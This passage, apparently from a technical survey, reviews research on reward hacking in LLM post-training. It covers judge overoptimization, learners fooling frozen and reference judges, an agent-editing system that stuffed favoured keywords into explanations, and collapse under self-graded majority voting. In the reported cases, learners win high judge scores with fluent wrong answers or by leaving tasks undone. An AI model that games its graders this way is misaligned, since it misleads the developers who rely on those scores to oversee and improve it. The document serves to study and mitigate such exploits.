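which peaks at $\ln d = c_1/c_2 - 1$. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because it halted the policy sooner on the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

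Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They prove that the gain in true quality over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit. More data raises it very slowly. Doubling it requires a logarithm four times as large, so with $p$ at one half, 10,000 comparisons would have to become about $10^{16}$.

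In the experiments, a 70B reward model supplied the preferences, and the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The theory treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution, so it leaves out features such as length that many responses share. It is also hard to apply to a judge that a developer has only prompted, because no one knows how many comparisons its training is equivalent to.

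### A test in which the true accuracy is known

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used school-level arithmetic problems whose final answers a program can check. The judge saw no reference answer, and the reward was based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was right. The learners were small Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. The table shows results for the 0.5B learner under three frozen judges. Acceptance and accuracy are for held-out problems at the start and after 150 steps. The false-positive rates are for training problems, and the later figure covers steps 101 to 150.

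| Frozen judge | Answers accepted | True accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

With the 3B judge, the judge–truth gap grew from 24 points to 66. The wrong answers that passed were usually fluent solutions with a mistake in the working, so a filter for malformed text would have missed them.

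Wang also trained both learners on the true labels, which raised the 1.5B learner's accuracy by 5.4 points. Under a judge, that learner's average accuracy never rose by more than 3.7 points at any evaluation, and with the weaker judges it ended below where it started. The 0.5B learner gained nothing detectable from the true labels either, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge may be weak evidence about that judge. Its falls to 25% and 9% are stronger evidence about the judges, because its accuracy did not collapse when it trained on the true labels.

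Under the 7B judge, the accuracy of the 0.5B learner's sampled answers rose from 23% to 47% during training, which could have misled a developer. At step 50, Wang found that most of the early rise came from the learner sampling its most likely answers more consistently. Its accuracy had barely changed when it always gave its most likely answer.

### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

Open-ended tasks have no such check, so researchers often treat a larger judge's scores as ground truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. It scored answers on a scale from 0 to 9 across a wide range of instructions, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models of 1.7B to 14B parameters as judges.

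The experiment used two kinds of training judge. Non-reasoning judges gave a score directly, while reasoning judges, which had up to 8B parameters, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning (distillation), then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The frozen judges then supplied the rewards for training three learners, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the learners' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

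Every learner that trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. With larger training judges, the reference scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge.

One of two remedies the researchers tried with the 14B judge was a KL penalty, with weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The Llama learner hacked the judge at every weight. GRPO's scaling may weaken the penalty, because a weight of $\beta$ acts like a weight of $\beta\sigma$ on the raw scores, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. When a learner's answers all score close to 9, $\sigma$ is small and so is the effective penalty.

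The other remedy was to give the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each instruction. This improved the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b but did not prevent hacking. Rubrics can fail even when the judge applies them well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two problems. The judge may credit a response with meeting a criterion when stronger judges disagree, or the rubric may omit something important. Stronger judges made the first problem much less common but didn't solve the second. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model as it was before training.

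*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each prompt's responses on a random subset of the criteria, so that a learner cannot rely on a fixed template. The method uses the same subset for every response in a group, which keeps the comparison between them fair. This feedback is noisier but still stationary. However, dropping criteria cannot make up for a criterion missing from the full rubric.

The distilled 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to work much better. Learners trained against them also reached nearly the maximum score from the training judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Learners trained against the 1.7B reasoning judge still got worse scores from the reference judge as training went on, but the decline was less severe than with the 1.7B non-reasoning judge.

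### What agreement on a test set leaves out

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges to match the reference scores using only reinforcement learning, without distillation. The table shows how closely six judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test examples. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Frozen judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores late in training |
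|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | High |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low |

The two 4B judges differ by less than one point in agreement, yet the reference judge scored their learners very differently. A developer choosing by agreement alone would pick the 14B judge with rubrics, even though its learners hacked it. The answers used to test agreement came from a pool of other models, not from the learners.

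Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain why a judge's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a learner will exploit its errors. A learner can exploit an error only if it sometimes produces answers that trigger it. They therefore calculate an error's exposure, the number of times per step that training would initially reward it, by multiplying the rate at which the starting policy produces that kind of bad answer, the judge's false-positive rate for such answers, and the number of responses per step. If 2% of 256 responses are of that kind and the judge accepts 60% of them, the exposure is about three.

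In 24 of the GRPO runs, exposure separated the errors that learners exploited from the errors they didn't with an AUROC of 0.974. This is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited error ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would give 0.5. The judge's overall accuracy gave 0.379. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited on hard problems in all three of its runs, while a related judge with an accuracy of 93.3% was exploited in only one of three.

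Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO's advantage calculation helps explain this. When a judge accepts just one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6, but if it accepts six, each gets about 0.6. A response that fools the judge therefore affects the learner much more on a hard problem than on an easy one.

These results come from an artificial setting in which Lyu and colleagues taught their small learners to produce the bad answers at known rates before reinforcement learning began. Without this initial training, the learners almost never produced them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The experiments show how a starting habit combines with a judge's error, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

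Testing a judge in advance can still be useful if the test answers come from the learner. Wang measured how well each judge separated right from wrong answers in the learner's output before training. Across 12 pairings of judge and learner, judges that scored higher on this test were generally fooled less (a rank correlation of −0.69). The scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, a much wider spread than between the two 4B judges, and were not precise enough to choose between similar judges. For example, a Llama judge and an OLMo judge of about the same size scored 0.84 and 0.83. By the end of training, the Llama judge's false-positive rate had risen 67% of the way from its initial value to 100%, while the OLMo judge's had risen 85% of the way.

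### When the reference judge is wrong too

Some learners got high scores from gpt-oss-120b without giving good answers. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that these learners had learned to leave a task undone and get the judge to score this as the correct response. The Llama learner trained against the distilled 4B judge used this strategy consistently in 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target the strategy, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

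The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another model compares each answer with one from a baseline system. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same Llama learner scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama learner, trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. GPT-4.1 had no part in training either learner, so an error can transfer from a Qwen3 judge to a judge from another family.

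In the table of agreement scores, a "low" entry therefore means that the learner fooled its training judge but not gpt-oss-120b, and a "high" entry can mean that it fooled both. At least two things could explain why distillation made the difference. The distilled judges may have learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that the same strategy worked on both. Or they may have been harder to fool, so that the learners had to find a more powerful strategy, which then also worked on GPT-4.1. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

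A stronger judge's score is therefore not ground truth, even if that judge took no part in training. Many studies rely on such a judge for their main results. Zhang and colleagues tested their learners with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model from the same family as two of their three learners. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tests its learners with gpt-oss-120b, the judge that was fooled in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The findings of these studies may well be right, since a learner needs enough training to learn how to fool a judge, and in Liu and colleagues' runs the sharp rise came only after hundreds of steps. But a rising score from a larger judge could mean either that the answers improved or that the learner became more persuasive. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people found out which had happened by reading the answers.

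### When the learner changes through its prompt

The same thing can happen without any change to a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems that improve an agent by editing its instructions. One language model proposes an edit, the agent attempts a set of test cases with the new instructions, and the system keeps the edit if the measured pass rate does not fall. The policy here is the model plus its prompt, because new instructions change the probability of every response.

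In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The editing model exploited this by instructing the agent to put those keywords in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The learner was updated by repeatedly keeping whatever scored higher, without gradients, so reward hacking does not depend on gradient updates.

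Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions. This judge rated the quality of code in 54 software repositories, and Wahi counted how often its rating exactly matched a reference rating. With the original instructions, the ratings matched on 25 repositories. Four rounds of changes, which included stricter definitions, caps on the score for known defects, and extra verification steps, produced between 23 and 25 matches. The sixth version kept the rubric's wording and only moved the judge's explanation ahead of its score. It produced 28 matches, and the average error fell from 0.72 points in the previous round to 0.57.

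That is three more repositories than the original version, from a single run of each. Only 15 of the 54 repositories had ratings from people, and a model calibrated to those ratings supplied the rest. There is therefore only modest evidence that explanations should come first, or that better rubrics never help. Wahi reports a clearer problem with the tuning. After tuning on the 15 repositories with human ratings, the judge matched the ratings for 80% of them but for only 51.9% of the full set, which implies about 41% of the other 39.

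Wahi lets mechanical checks overrule the judge. A language model still reviews each proposed edit, but it cannot approve one that breaks a fixed rule, and the system reverses any edit that lowers the measured pass rate. In about 50 rounds of editing, the system reversed six edits that the reviewing model had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This check only catches edits that lower the measured score, so an edit that raised the score by exploiting the judge's weaknesses would pass it.

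### Why developers still freeze the judge

If the judge is frozen, a higher average score on the same prompts must come from a change in the learner's responses, apart from sampling noise. If the judge also changes, a higher score could instead mean that the judge has become more lenient. Experiments that retrain the judge therefore need a frozen one as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both used frozen scoring models, partly for stability.

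A frozen judge's errors also do not change, so developers can look for them before training. Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions of which error each learner would exploit first, and in six runs with only two planted errors, all the predictions were correct. Such predictions would be less useful if the judge's false-positive rates changed during the run.

In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one known error, and each learner exploited another error instead. They had predicted the replacement in three of the four runs. A developer who blocks errors one at a time may therefore need to repeat the audit after every fix. Each fix also creates a new judge, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old judge's.

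To keep the signal constant, developers also have to freeze the sampling settings and the code that reads the verdict, since that code can distort the score. Wahi describes an early system in which a model replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving scores in the expected format, and the code silently recorded a 3 out of 5 whenever it found no score. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken judge as an improvement.

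When the judge is frozen, a change in its score shows that the learner has changed, but not whether it has improved. In the opening example, the best policy has an accuracy of 89% and a KL divergence of somewhat less than one from the starting policy. A developer couldn't identify this point from the judge's score, because the score rises both before and after it. Finding it requires an outside check, and Liu and colleagues' results show that a larger judge may not be good enough for this.

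## What happens when the learner grades its own answers?

A model trained on its own grades usually improves at first. Its most common answer to a question tends to be right more often than a single attempt, and training makes it give that answer more often. With longer training, the model can start giving the same answer to every question. It then gives itself nearly perfect scores while its accuracy collapses.

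### Three ways for a model to grade itself

Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models in 2024. As Fu, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the model writes candidate responses to a prompt, scores them itself and trains on those scores. The improved model then does the scoring in the next round. Even if the grading instructions stay the same, the weights of the model applying them change. An update meant to improve the model's essays could therefore also make it grade the same essay more leniently than before.

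Majority voting needs no grading instructions. The learner answers a question many times, and each response scores 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. This only works when a program can compare final answers, as in mathematics. A response's score depends on the learner's other answers to the same question, and it changes only when a different answer becomes the most common.

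Developers can also score a response by the model's confidence in it, such as the log-probability the model assigns to it. Related methods reward low entropy or high self-certainty, both of which measure how concentrated the model's next-word probabilities are. Confidence scores change with every update, rising for responses that training has just made more likely.

When a learner grades its own answers, the scores depend on its weights. Standard training code treats the scores as constants, so it drops the gradient term that comes from this dependence.

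### What voting does to a single question

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the learner gives the right one with probability $p$. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses an update in which a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. If $p$ is 0.6 and the right answer wins the vote, right responses have an advantage of 0.4 and wrong ones have −0.6. The update raises $p$, which widens the right answer's lead in the next vote, and $p$ keeps rising toward 1.

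If $p$, the learner's chance of being right, starts at 0.4, the wrong answer usually wins the vote. Wrong responses then have an advantage of 0.4 and right ones have −0.6, so $p$ falls toward 0 and the learner ends up always wrong.

A vote among a limited number of samples sometimes goes the other way. If $k$ of $n$ samples give the right answer, the combined update changes the log-odds of the right answer by an amount proportional to

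$$+\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\ \text{ if } k > \tfrac{n}{2}, \qquad -\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\ \text{ if } k < \tfrac{n}{2}$$

With 32 samples and $p = 0.6$, the right answer wins the majority vote about 87% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins. Some early updates therefore lower $p$, but on average the updates raise it, and the wrong answer wins less often as $p$ rises. When $p$ is close to one half, which answer takes over depends on chance.

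A KL penalty limits how far this goes. If the vote stays the same, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a learner that starts at 60% stops at about 80%, and one that starts at 40% stops at about 20%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first ends within a tenth of a percentage point of 100%, and the second within a tenth of a percentage point of 0%.

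Voting raises average accuracy only if the learner's most common answer is right on enough questions. Suppose a learner is right 60% of the time on 70 questions and 40% of the time on another 30. Its average accuracy is 54%, and voting would raise it to 70%. With 50 questions of each kind, its accuracy would be 50% both before and after voting.

Real mathematics problems are more favourable than this because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the learner is right 30% of the time and no wrong answer makes up more than 10% of its responses, the right answer usually wins the vote, and voting can raise accuracy from 30% to nearly 100%.

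### Why one answer to every question earns full reward

The voting reward measures agreement among the learner's responses to one question, so a learner that always gives the same answer to a given question earns full reward, whether that answer is right or wrong. For example, a learner that answers "0" to every question earns a reward of 1 for every response.

When every answer a policy gives earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards no longer change the policy. Always answering "0" is therefore a stable point.

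Because the learner uses the same weights for every question, it can be easier to learn to give the same answer to every question than to learn thousands of separate answers. Suppose that on easy questions, the learner gives the right answer 80% of the time and "0" 2% of the time. On hard questions, it gives "0" 20% of the time and every other answer less often, so "0" usually wins the vote.

Now suppose that one weight controls the log-odds of answering "0" on every question. Increasing this weight raises the expected reward on a hard question at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. On an easy question, it lowers the expected reward at a rate of $0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.016$, because "0" takes probability from the winning answer. The effect of one hard question therefore cancels that of ten easy ones.

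As "0" becomes more common, it starts to win votes on questions where no answer had a clear lead, and training on those questions then makes "0" more common still. Training on easy questions also counteracts this shift more strongly once "0" begins to appear among their answers. A full collapse is not inevitable in this example, but it becomes more likely as the share of hard questions grows.

### Early gains and later collapse

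Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, using only its own votes as feedback. Each training step used 16 problems and 32 responses per problem, with a KL weight of 0.001. They measured accuracy on separate competition problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

With voting, the learner's peak accuracy was roughly double the starting model's accuracy on all three training sets. On two of them, MATH and older AIME problems, it matched the peak accuracy from training on true answers, within statistical uncertainty.

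The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy initially rose about as fast as with true labels. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the accuracy that true labels eventually produced, and then fell. At the peak, the learner had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so the decline began before it had seen the whole set once.

As accuracy collapsed, the learner's reward from its own votes jumped, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by a final answer that barely depended on the question. A similar collapse occurred on MATH, but only after more than two passes through the data.

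In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested voting on more models and subjects, with 1,024 training questions. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, and it did so on both mathematics and science questions. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B made temporary gains on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as its policy converged toward a single output. So not every model makes early gains like those Shafayat and colleagues found, and the later collapse can also happen outside mathematics.

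*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a response from a learner trained on votes. The question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a fraction. The response correctly calculates $109 + 33 = 142$, then gives 0 as the answer. The learner could evidently still solve the problem, but training had led it to give a final answer that didn't follow from its working. In the outputs that Shafayat and colleagues describe, the working had disappeared as well.

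### Why wrong votes can still produce useful updates

If each question's vote affected only that question, training could not raise accuracy above that of the starting model's majority answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier experiment that exceeded this limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were initially right on 66.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set. After training on votes, its majority answers were right on 85.2%, and its single responses were, on average, right more than 66.4% of the time.

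Their explanation is that a model learns from a whole batch of questions at once. In the batches they measured, a question's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the learner's output on that question. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the 256 questions in the first batch. The combined update still increased expected true accuracy on 82% of those 76.

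Wilson and colleagues compare the update from votes with the update that true labels would have produced from the same responses:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

Here $s$ is the fraction of the true-label update that is missing from the voting update, so a positive $s$ makes the step smaller. $E_\perp$ is the part of the voting update that points in an unrelated direction, and it changes the step's direction.

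Errors on different questions largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions. Seventy-six such errors of equal size add up to only about nine times the size of one, compared with seventy-six times if they all point in the same direction. The useful parts of the update share a direction, so in a large batch they are much larger than the combined unrelated errors, however many labels are wrong.

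Suppose random labelling mistakes flip each 0 or 1 reward with probability $\varepsilon$. If the correct reward is $r$, the expected reward becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$. Subtracting the average reward removes the constant, so the expected update keeps its direction and is $1-2\varepsilon$ times as large. If 30% of the rewards are flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original size.

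Wilson and colleagues tested this on responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table shows the estimated cosine between the expected update from each reward and the expected update from true labels. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and a negative value means the reward's update points partly away from the true-label update. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

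| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| True labels with random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels with flips based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels with flips based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote for the answer with most self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty as the reward | Not applicable | 0.90 |
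| Response length as the reward | Not applicable | −0.42 |

The length-based flips penalised the longest right responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. Randomly flipping the same number of rewards did not detectably harm the direction. For majority voting, the cosine was 1 within error on all five models tested.

These comparisons leave out questions where every response is right or every response is wrong, because true labels then provide no update to compare with. This excluded 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, although votes often still provided an update on them. The exclusion matters because it removes the hard questions that the learner never answers correctly, where a default answer such as "0" is most likely to win the vote.

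The training runs were also short. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, the update from votes still delivered 98% of the true-label update and pointed only 14 degrees away from it. But majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. In the run with votes, the judge–truth gap had grown from 9 points to 15.

Errors from successive steps can also add up. Wilson and colleagues found that voting errors tended slightly to point in the same direction over nine steps. The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true-label updates. The effect is small over nine steps, but Shafayat and colleagues' learner ran for hundreds of steps before it collapsed.

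The two sets of findings are consistent. A growing preference for the same answer on every question pushes errors in the same direction, so large batches would reinforce them instead of cancelling them. Wilson and colleagues show why voting works before such a preference develops. They do not follow a run through a collapse, so the point at which the errors become shared remains unmeasured.

### What the guarantee for self-rewarding covers

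Fu and colleagues prove a result about repeated self-rewarding, but the reward in their theory is the log-probability of the response, not a prompted verdict. In each round, the model generates pairs of responses and trains on the difference between their log-probabilities, with a KL penalty toward the model from the previous round. If $\beta$ is the weight of that penalty, the exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

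With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If there are two possible responses and one starts at 60%, its probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The other falls from 40% to 4% over the same three rounds, whether or not it is right.

The theorem concerns the response that the model considers most likely, $y_t^*(x)$. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, it limits $F$, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite response a probability of no more than $1-\delta$:

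$$F\ \lesssim\ \frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}$$

Here $A = 1/\sqrt c$ is the same however many rounds there are, while $B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0/(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}$ shrinks with each round.

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The number $\kappa_0$ describes the starting model's lack of confidence: it is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's favourite response. The result relies on several assumptions:

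- The class of models that training can reach includes the optimal policy for the penalised objective.
- On every prompt and in every round, the favourite response has a probability of at least $c$.
- The log-probability of the favourite always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma$.
- The penalty weight $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt n$.

The last assumption makes the updates very large. With 10,000 pairs, $\beta$ could be about 0.01, so the exact update would raise each probability to the 101st power, turning a 60% preference into near-certainty in one round.

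Extra rounds of training improve the bound stated by Fu and colleagues by at most a factor of two. Their definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $1/c$ can never be smaller than $\kappa_0$, and $B_T$ therefore never exceeds $A$. Fu and colleagues instead emphasise that $B_T$ shrinks exponentially, which they interpret as repeated training overcoming a poor start.

The value of $A$ can also be large. If a response has 100 words and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. Then $A$ is at least 194, and the bound is not very informative unless $n$ is in the millions.

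The theorem does not require the favourite response to be correct, so a model that repeats one phrase with complete confidence would satisfy its conclusion. Fu and colleagues say that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference, and they describe the result as internal consistency.

Log-probability can also favour a different answer from the one that would win a vote. Suppose a learner has 60 ways of writing a correct solution, each with a probability of 1%, and one short wrong response with a probability of 3%. The correct solutions have a total probability of 60%, so the right answer wins the vote. But with $\beta = 1$, two rounds of training on log-probability raise the starting probabilities to the fourth power, and the wrong response becomes more likely than all the correct solutions together.

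Training on related confidence scores has often failed. Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tested. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang and colleagues show a learner trained to minimise entropy repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. Repetition makes the next word easy to predict, so it earns a high score. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that learners become confident, as these did.

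### Freezing or slowing down the grader

Collecting the votes before training can keep the learner from settling on one answer for every question. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote on each question and used the majority answers as fixed labels. A learner that always answered "0" would then earn a reward only on questions where the label was 0. Training was much more stable than with current votes, and accuracy was comparable.

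Learners can tolerate many wrong labels when the labels are fixed. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Wrong labels alone therefore cannot explain why current votes led one of these models to collapse on science questions.

Fixed labels may provide less useful updates as the learner improves. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as current votes but recovered far less of the update that true labels would give. Under their criterion, this can happen because the direction of the errors matters as well as their number. Shafayat and colleagues found comparable accuracy, which suggests that this loss does not always matter in practice.

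The second version of *Co-rewarding* is a compromise. A separate copy of the model, called the teacher, votes on each question, and the learner earns a reward for matching its majority answer. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly toward the learner's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{learner}}$$

The value of $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher changes more and more slowly. At the end of a 300-step run, the starting model would still contribute slightly more than a fifth of the teacher's weights.

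The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Learner's current votes | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Frozen teacher's votes | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher's votes | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
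| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

The slowly updated teacher did better than the frozen one on all four tests, although the margin was tiny on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Training with true answers did better still on every test except GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The starting model scored far lower on GSM8K than on the harder MATH-500, so much of the improvement on GSM8K may have come from learning the expected answer format.

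Validation accuracy collapsed in the run with current votes, yet that learner's results in the table are fairly good. The figures probably come from a checkpoint before the collapse. They therefore understate the practical difference between the methods for a developer who has no labelled examples to choose a checkpoint with.

The runs with a slowly updated teacher stayed stable for the roughly 300 steps that Zhang and colleagues plot. But the constant answer is still a stable point, because a teacher that slowly copies a collapsed learner would eventually give the same answer. In the earlier two-response example, smaller steps slowed a self-reinforcing preference without stopping it, and a slow teacher may likewise only delay collapse. The published runs do not show whether training stays stable over thousands of steps.

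The first version of *Co-rewarding* uses two wordings of each question. The learner's majority answer to one wording provides the label for the other. Training stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Rewording a question can reveal an answer that depends on phrasing, but it can't catch a learner that always outputs "0", because its answers to both wordings will match.

For prompted verdicts, the evidence on freezing the grader is much more limited. Stranges and Yang tested one learner trained with their Fixed Judge and another trained with their Moving Judge against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the better response. The Fixed Judge learner won 52.0% of its comparisons, the Moving Judge learner won 51.3%, and a learner trained on random judgments won 49.9%.

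With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the experiment could not distinguish the two judges or show that either learner had improved on the original model.

The difference may also have been small because the learner, and therefore a judge that shares its weights, probably changed little during training. The DPO loss starts at $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, because the learner and the reference model are initially the same. It fell by only 0.0059 with the Fixed Judge and 0.0033 with the Moving Judge, less than 1% of the starting value in both cases. The smaller fall with the Moving Judge fits the paper's hypothesis of non-stationary targets but does not confirm it. A useful test would need a run in which the learner changes much more.

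### When self-grading improves a model

The learner's most common answer has to be right on enough questions. A developer can estimate this from a small labelled sample by comparing the accuracy of the most common answers with that of single responses. If the two are about equal, making those answers more common will not help much by itself.

Shafayat and colleagues significantly delayed reward hacking by training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Accuracy kept rising over three passes through this smaller set and reached a level comparable to training on the full set with true labels. At 16 problems per step, three passes take about 1,090 steps, roughly twice as many as the learner took to reach its peak on the full set.

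They selected the problems either by the starting model's true accuracy or by how often it gave its most common answer. The second method also worked, and it requires no labels. It would be riskier in a subject where the model shares a widespread misconception, because many of the questions the model answers most consistently could be ones it gets wrong.

The starting model's training also matters. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained nothing from voting on mathematics problems, so Rahman and colleagues took its base version and trained it further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. After this training, voting produced substantial gains when they also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions that included the reasoning, but it did not help when they used final solutions without the reasoning.

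The developer also has to stop training before accuracy falls, and cannot tell when to do so from the self-assigned score. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, and checked accuracy against the true answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this sample as on their other test sets. A small answer key was therefore enough to choose a good stopping point, although this means the method needs some labels.

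Stopping training matters less when the learner trains repeatedly on a few fixed questions. Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without using their answers, then tested it on the same problems. On nearly every problem, the learner soon settled on a single answer, so there were almost no reward differences left to learn from, and its accuracy stayed high. On a large training set, new questions keep pushing the learner's answers toward agreement, which it can achieve by giving the same answer to every question.

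These conditions are harder to check for open-ended writing. Two good essays rarely match word for word, so there is no majority answer to count, and no short answer key can show when quality starts to fall. Self-grading can still help if the model recognises good writing more reliably than it produces it. That advantage has to last as training changes the weights that both abilities depend on, and Stranges and Yang's learners changed too little to test whether it does.

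## Does a panel of judges, or a judge that answers first, remove shared errors?

A learner that grades itself may reward its own mistakes, so developers often use other models as judges. A panel of several models can correct mistakes that only one of them makes. It is much less effective against mistakes the models share, and training moves the learner toward those shared mistakes. A judge that works out its own answer before using the learner's has done much better in experiments, but mainly on tasks where a program can compare the two answers.

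### How many independent opinions does a panel hold?

Panels rely on different judges making different mistakes. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 describes the ideal case. If every member of a group is right more than half the time and the members err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable, approaching certainty, as the group grows. Suppose each of three independent judges accepts 20% of wrong answers. A majority accepts about 10% of them, and all three accept the same wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

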